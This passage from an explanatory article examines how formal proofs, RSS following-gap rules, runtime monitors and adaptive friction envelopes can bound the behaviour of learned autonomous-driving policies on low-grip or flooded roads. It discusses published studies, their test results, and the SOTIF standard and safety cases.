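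The developer also chooses the range of friction that the proof covers. Including ice makes the proof more useful, but the property may then be false. In the braking example, 40 m is enough only if μ is at least 0.29. For the proof to hold down to μ = 0.1, the car could not be going faster than 8.9 m/s when the obstacle appears. The developer can accept that limit on every road, leave ice out of the proof, or make the range depend on an estimate of grip during the drive.

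The hardest gap to close is between the physical conditions on the road and the sensor data the policy receives. Suppose we want to prove that a car never enters impassable water. In a simulator we can define "impassable" as deeper than 30 cm, for instance, but the policy receives camera images or lidar points, not the depth. The proof would need a formula that picks out every image of deep water and no image of a harmless puddle, and nobody has such a formula. A developer who had one could install it in the car as a detector and would have much less need for the proof.

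One substitute is to prove that the policy's output barely changes when each pixel changes by a small amount. This property is easy to state precisely, but snow changes many pixels by a lot, and a few centimetres of extra water may change hardly any. Another substitute is to use a network that generates images, as in the emergency braking problem. The proof then covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply in fog if the generator never produces foggy images.

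### How large is a safe following gap?

A safety envelope avoids part of this difficulty by limiting what the car may do, regardless of how the policy reached its decision. The most common example is a minimum gap to the car ahead. Suppose the leader is travelling at speed v_L and brakes to a stop with deceleration b_L. It covers v_L²/(2b_L). The follower, at speed v, covers vρ during its reaction time ρ and then v²/(2b_F) while braking with deceleration b_F. To stop behind the leader, it needs a gap of at least

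d = vρ + v²/(2b_F) − v_L²/(2b_L)

The table applies this to two cars at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s.

| Leader's μ | Follower's μ | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.5 m |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 m |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 31 m |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 108 m |

With equal grip, the two vehicles' braking distances cancel, so the gap only has to cover the distance travelled during the reaction time and is the same on snow as on dry asphalt. The danger arises when the leader has more grip, for example because it has winter tyres or is braking on a gritted stretch that the follower has not yet reached.

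Even a gap of 31 m is enough only if the leader can't stop faster than its brakes allow. If the leader hits a stranded lorry and stops almost at once, the follower needs its full stopping distance of about 46 m. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules published in 2017, also allows for a follower that is still accelerating during its reaction time. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s², the required gap rises from 31 m to 37 m.

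### Enforcing the gap on a learned policy

A rule like this can support a proof that covers a trip of any length. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models two cars on a single straight lane. The rear car can always brake with at least a stated minimum deceleration, and the front car never brakes harder than a stated maximum. The rear car may take any action that still leaves it enough room to brake safely at its next decision. If the rear car starts with enough room and every permitted action preserves this, it will still have enough room after any number of decisions. The researchers checked this argument with a theorem prover.

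The proof is about the rule and doesn't guarantee that a policy will follow it. Prebet and colleagues trained a small network to brake, coast or accelerate in a highway simulator, then used a verification tool to search for situations in which it chose an unsafe action. The tool found nearly 15,000 regions of such situations. In one test, the car in front made an emergency stop and the learned driver could use only the minimum braking. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a state in which a crash was avoidable. Cars in the training traffic had rarely braked hard, so the network had not learned to prepare for hard braking.

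The researchers then added a runtime monitor, which checks each action against the proven rule and replaces unsafe actions with braking. Crashes fell to zero. A second method, called a shield, chooses the network's most probable action among those the rule permits, and there were no crashes with it either.

They also trained a second network in traffic where vehicles braked hard more often. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but verification found 11,059 regions with unsafe actions, and simulations started from these regions produced thousands of crashes. Like any statistical test, the 1,000 runs could miss rare failures, which the verification tool could search for directly.

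A few of those crashes happened despite an emergency stop, although the proof had ruled such crashes out. They happened because the simulator advanced time in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps. The simulator's original "brake" command could also make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed that might still be above the current one. If a simulator of a dry, straight road can differ this much from its own written description, a model of a real car on slush may be much further off.

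An envelope that covers steering as well as braking also needs a rule for how much of each to give up when the tyres can't supply both. Suppose a policy on snow requests 2.5 m/s² of braking and 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Together these need 3.5 m/s², but a μ of 0.3 allows only 2.9. Software that picks the nearest permitted action would reduce both to about 2.1 m/s², while software that protects braking would keep it at 2.5 and cut the sideways acceleration to about 1.6. The envelope therefore influences whether the car mainly brakes or mainly swerves, even though it is meant only to keep the car within the friction circle.

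### Adapting the envelope to the road

The proof by Prebet and colleagues needs a minimum deceleration that the car can always achieve. If the developer sets it for ice, the car has to keep 108 m behind a leader that might have dry grip, but if it is set for dry asphalt, the guarantee fails on ice. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by changing the limits as the car drives.

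Every two seconds, a vision-language model examines the front camera's image and labels the road surface as dry, wet or snowy. It also labels the weather, the time of day and the amount of artificial light. A fixed table converts the surface label into a μ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the other labels produce a visibility score o between 0 and 1. The envelope uses these two numbers in three ways:

- The car's combined braking and steering must stay within the friction circle for the estimated μ.
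- The gap to the car ahead must satisfy the RSS formula, with the follower's braking limited to μg, plus a margin for poor visibility.
- Any sideways drift must be small enough for the car to stop it before the edge of the lane.

The visibility margin is

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

where d₀ and τ set its full size and α is at most 1. With α = 0.5, a car that loses a quarter of its visibility score already gets half the full margin. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite, a margin that grows little at first, but their formula doesn't behave that way.

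Within these limits, a conventional controller, not a learned policy, optimises a short plan to choose the steering and braking 20 times a second. It slows down before bends where grip is low. Yang and colleagues expect the envelope to work with almost any controller, but they report no test of it on an end-to-end driving network.

In the hardest test, run in the CARLA simulator, the car followed another at 40 to 90 km/h, and the lead car then braked hard to a stop. A run succeeded if the car stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. Each percentage below is based on 18 runs.

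| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, heavy rain at night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| Envelope fixed for dry, clear conditions | 100% | 94% | 50% |
| Adapts to visibility only | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Adapts to grip only | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Adapts to both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On snow, the version that adapted only to visibility kept a longer gap but still assumed the grip of dry asphalt, so it steered harder than the tyres allowed and left the lane in half of its runs. In the rain, the version that adapted only to grip had the right μ but followed more closely. In one run, it had to brake so hard when the leader stopped that too little grip remained for steering. The visibility-only version had the wrong μ, but its longer gap let it brake gently enough that the error didn't matter.

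Yang and colleagues conclude that the two adaptations are complementary. Adding grip raised successes on snow from 9 of 18 runs to all 18, which is strong evidence that it helps. The explanation for visibility is physically sensible, but the evidence is weak because it rests on that one failed run in the rain, and 17 successes out of 18 are too close to 18 out of 18 to tell apart.

In a further test on snow, with no other car, controllers that did not adapt kept to the lane in only 6 of 18 runs because they entered bends too fast. The adaptive controller stayed in its lane in all 18 by slowing to an average of 44 km/h. Its smallest distance from the lane edge averaged 18 cm, which left little room for error. When following a car that drove at constant speed, it increased its average gap from 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night. All four controllers completed all of these car-following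 runs, so these tests show that the adaptive controller was more cautious, but not that its caution prevented crashes.

### When the estimate is wrong

An envelope's guarantee depends on its estimate of grip. Suppose the follower in the earlier example has μ = 0.3, but its envelope uses the leader's value, μ = 0.8. The follower then keeps a gap of 7.5 m instead of 31 m. If the leader brakes fully, the follower hits it about 1.5 seconds later at a closing speed of about 9 m/s, even though the envelope's software enforced its rule correctly.

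Yang and colleagues' model identified the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images and got all four labels right in 98.3%, up from 42.5% before this extra training. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images. Even at 99.4% accuracy, a car that checks the road every two seconds would get about ten wrong surface labels per hour. Isolated mistakes may do little harm, since the next label corrects them. On a real road, though, mistakes would tend to come in runs, because whatever made one image misleading would usually still be there two seconds later.

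The system also has no label for ice. If black ice looks like a dry or wet road, the table assigns it a μ of 0.8 or 0.4, when the true value may be 0.1. Choosing more accurately among the three labels would not fix this.

Its labels can also arrive late. After the road changes, it may take two seconds to get the next image and another 1.2 seconds to get the answer. A car at 15 m/s covers 48 m in that time. The delay is harmless if the camera can recognise snow from more than 48 m away, but a short patch of slush beyond a bend may only come into view at a shorter distance.

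The car could use a cautious estimate, such as the lowest μ that the evidence allows, but whenever it could not rule out ice, it would then have to stay 108 m behind a leader with good grip. At 15 m/s, that gap takes more than seven seconds to cover, and other drivers would pull into it. Each time one did, the car would have to drop back again.

A cut-in can also leave the car with no permitted action. If another driver pulls in 10 m ahead on snow, the gap is too short and no braking can restore it immediately. The software then needs a separate rule for choosing the least bad option. Hard braking restores the gap soonest, but it uses grip the car needs for steering.

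### Why stopping is not always safe

Every envelope relies on a fallback manoeuvre that the car can perform if the policy proposes something unsafe. The usual fallback is to brake in lane, which suits a car that is following another. In the proof by Prebet and colleagues, a car in front of another accelerates instead, because the danger comes from behind. Their model includes only one other car at a time. If a car has one car in front and another close behind, the two fallbacks conflict.

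Poor grip makes this conflict worse. If our car brakes fully from 15 m/s at μ = 0.8 and the car behind has μ = 0.3, that car needs to be 31 m back to avoid hitting us. Our car may be able to measure the gap, but it can't detect the condition of the other car's tyres.

A stopped car is also an obstacle. If it stops in its lane on snow, in fog with 30 m of visibility, a driver who arrives at 15 m/s will hit it at 7 m/s even after braking, as in the brake-or-swerve example. Moving slowly with its lights on may be safer than stopping there, if the car can see well enough to move at all.

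On a flooded road, the water may rise around a stopped car. Stopping short of the water avoids this but can block the way out for others, as a Waymo did on Oak Street in San Francisco. Turning back works only if the road behind is still clear. Pulling over works only if there is a verge and the car can detect its edge, which is hard under snow. Asking a remote operator for help takes time, and in a storm many cars may need it at once.

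The safest fallback can therefore change during a single trip, and it may no longer be available by the time the car needs it. For example, a driver can easily turn off before a low bridge, but has no easy choice after reaching the water. Waymo's interim restrictions after the San Antonio flood follow the same reasoning, since they are meant to keep cars away from roads that may flood.

A developer could add this to the envelope by requiring the car to always have at least one usable fallback. On a narrow road with water ahead, the car would then have to turn round while it still had room. This is similar to the rule that Prebet and colleagues proved, which allows an action only if the car can still brake safely afterwards. Extending that rule to floods would require defining which roads the car can use, which again raises the problem of defining impassable water.

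### What standards and regulators ask for

SOTIF, the standard ISO 21448, complements ISO 26262, which deals with hardware and software faults. Chandra Shekar and colleagues explain that fault analysis would not detect a learned policy that fails on a surface it never trained on, because nothing has malfunctioned.

SOTIF focuses on triggering conditions instead. Chandra Shekar and colleagues asked four questions about each physical limit to find these conditions for their J-turn controller. The table gives their answers for the friction circle.

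| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How can the manoeuvre break the limit? | The tyres reach their maximum force |
| Which measurement would reveal it? | Peak sideways acceleration |
| Which control decision would cause it? | Steering harder than friction allows |
| Which condition makes that decision more likely? | Weather and road friction |

The researchers used the last answer as one of the factors in their tests. Answering the four questions doesn't require knowing why the controller would steer too hard, so a developer could answer them for a network that nobody can interpret. The researchers used the method to gather evidence about a controller and did not try to certify a product.

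Such evidence can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case for floods, the developer might claim that the car avoids areas where flooding is likely, detects water from far enough away, and has a safe manoeuvre available when it does. The developer must support each claim with tests, analysis or records from the road.

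A developer can make this argument without explaining how the policy works, but an explanation can show whether the evidence applies. For example, 500 successful tests on icy roads are poor evidence about black ice if the policy was responding to snowy verges. A developer who knows this can test the policy on icy roads without snowy verges. Otherwise, the safety case depends on an untested assumption that the policy will respond the same way on other icy roads.

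Regulators can also ask for explanations after something has gone wrong, but a recall can proceed without a public one. Waymo's public report on its flood recall didn't say why the cars kept going, and NHTSA objected in its follow-up letter to the missing remedy rather than the missing explanation.

NHTSA's July questions to Tesla about crashes in poor visibility went further. Even full answers might show that a car detected the vehicle ahead but planned badly, and still not explain why the network produced that plan.
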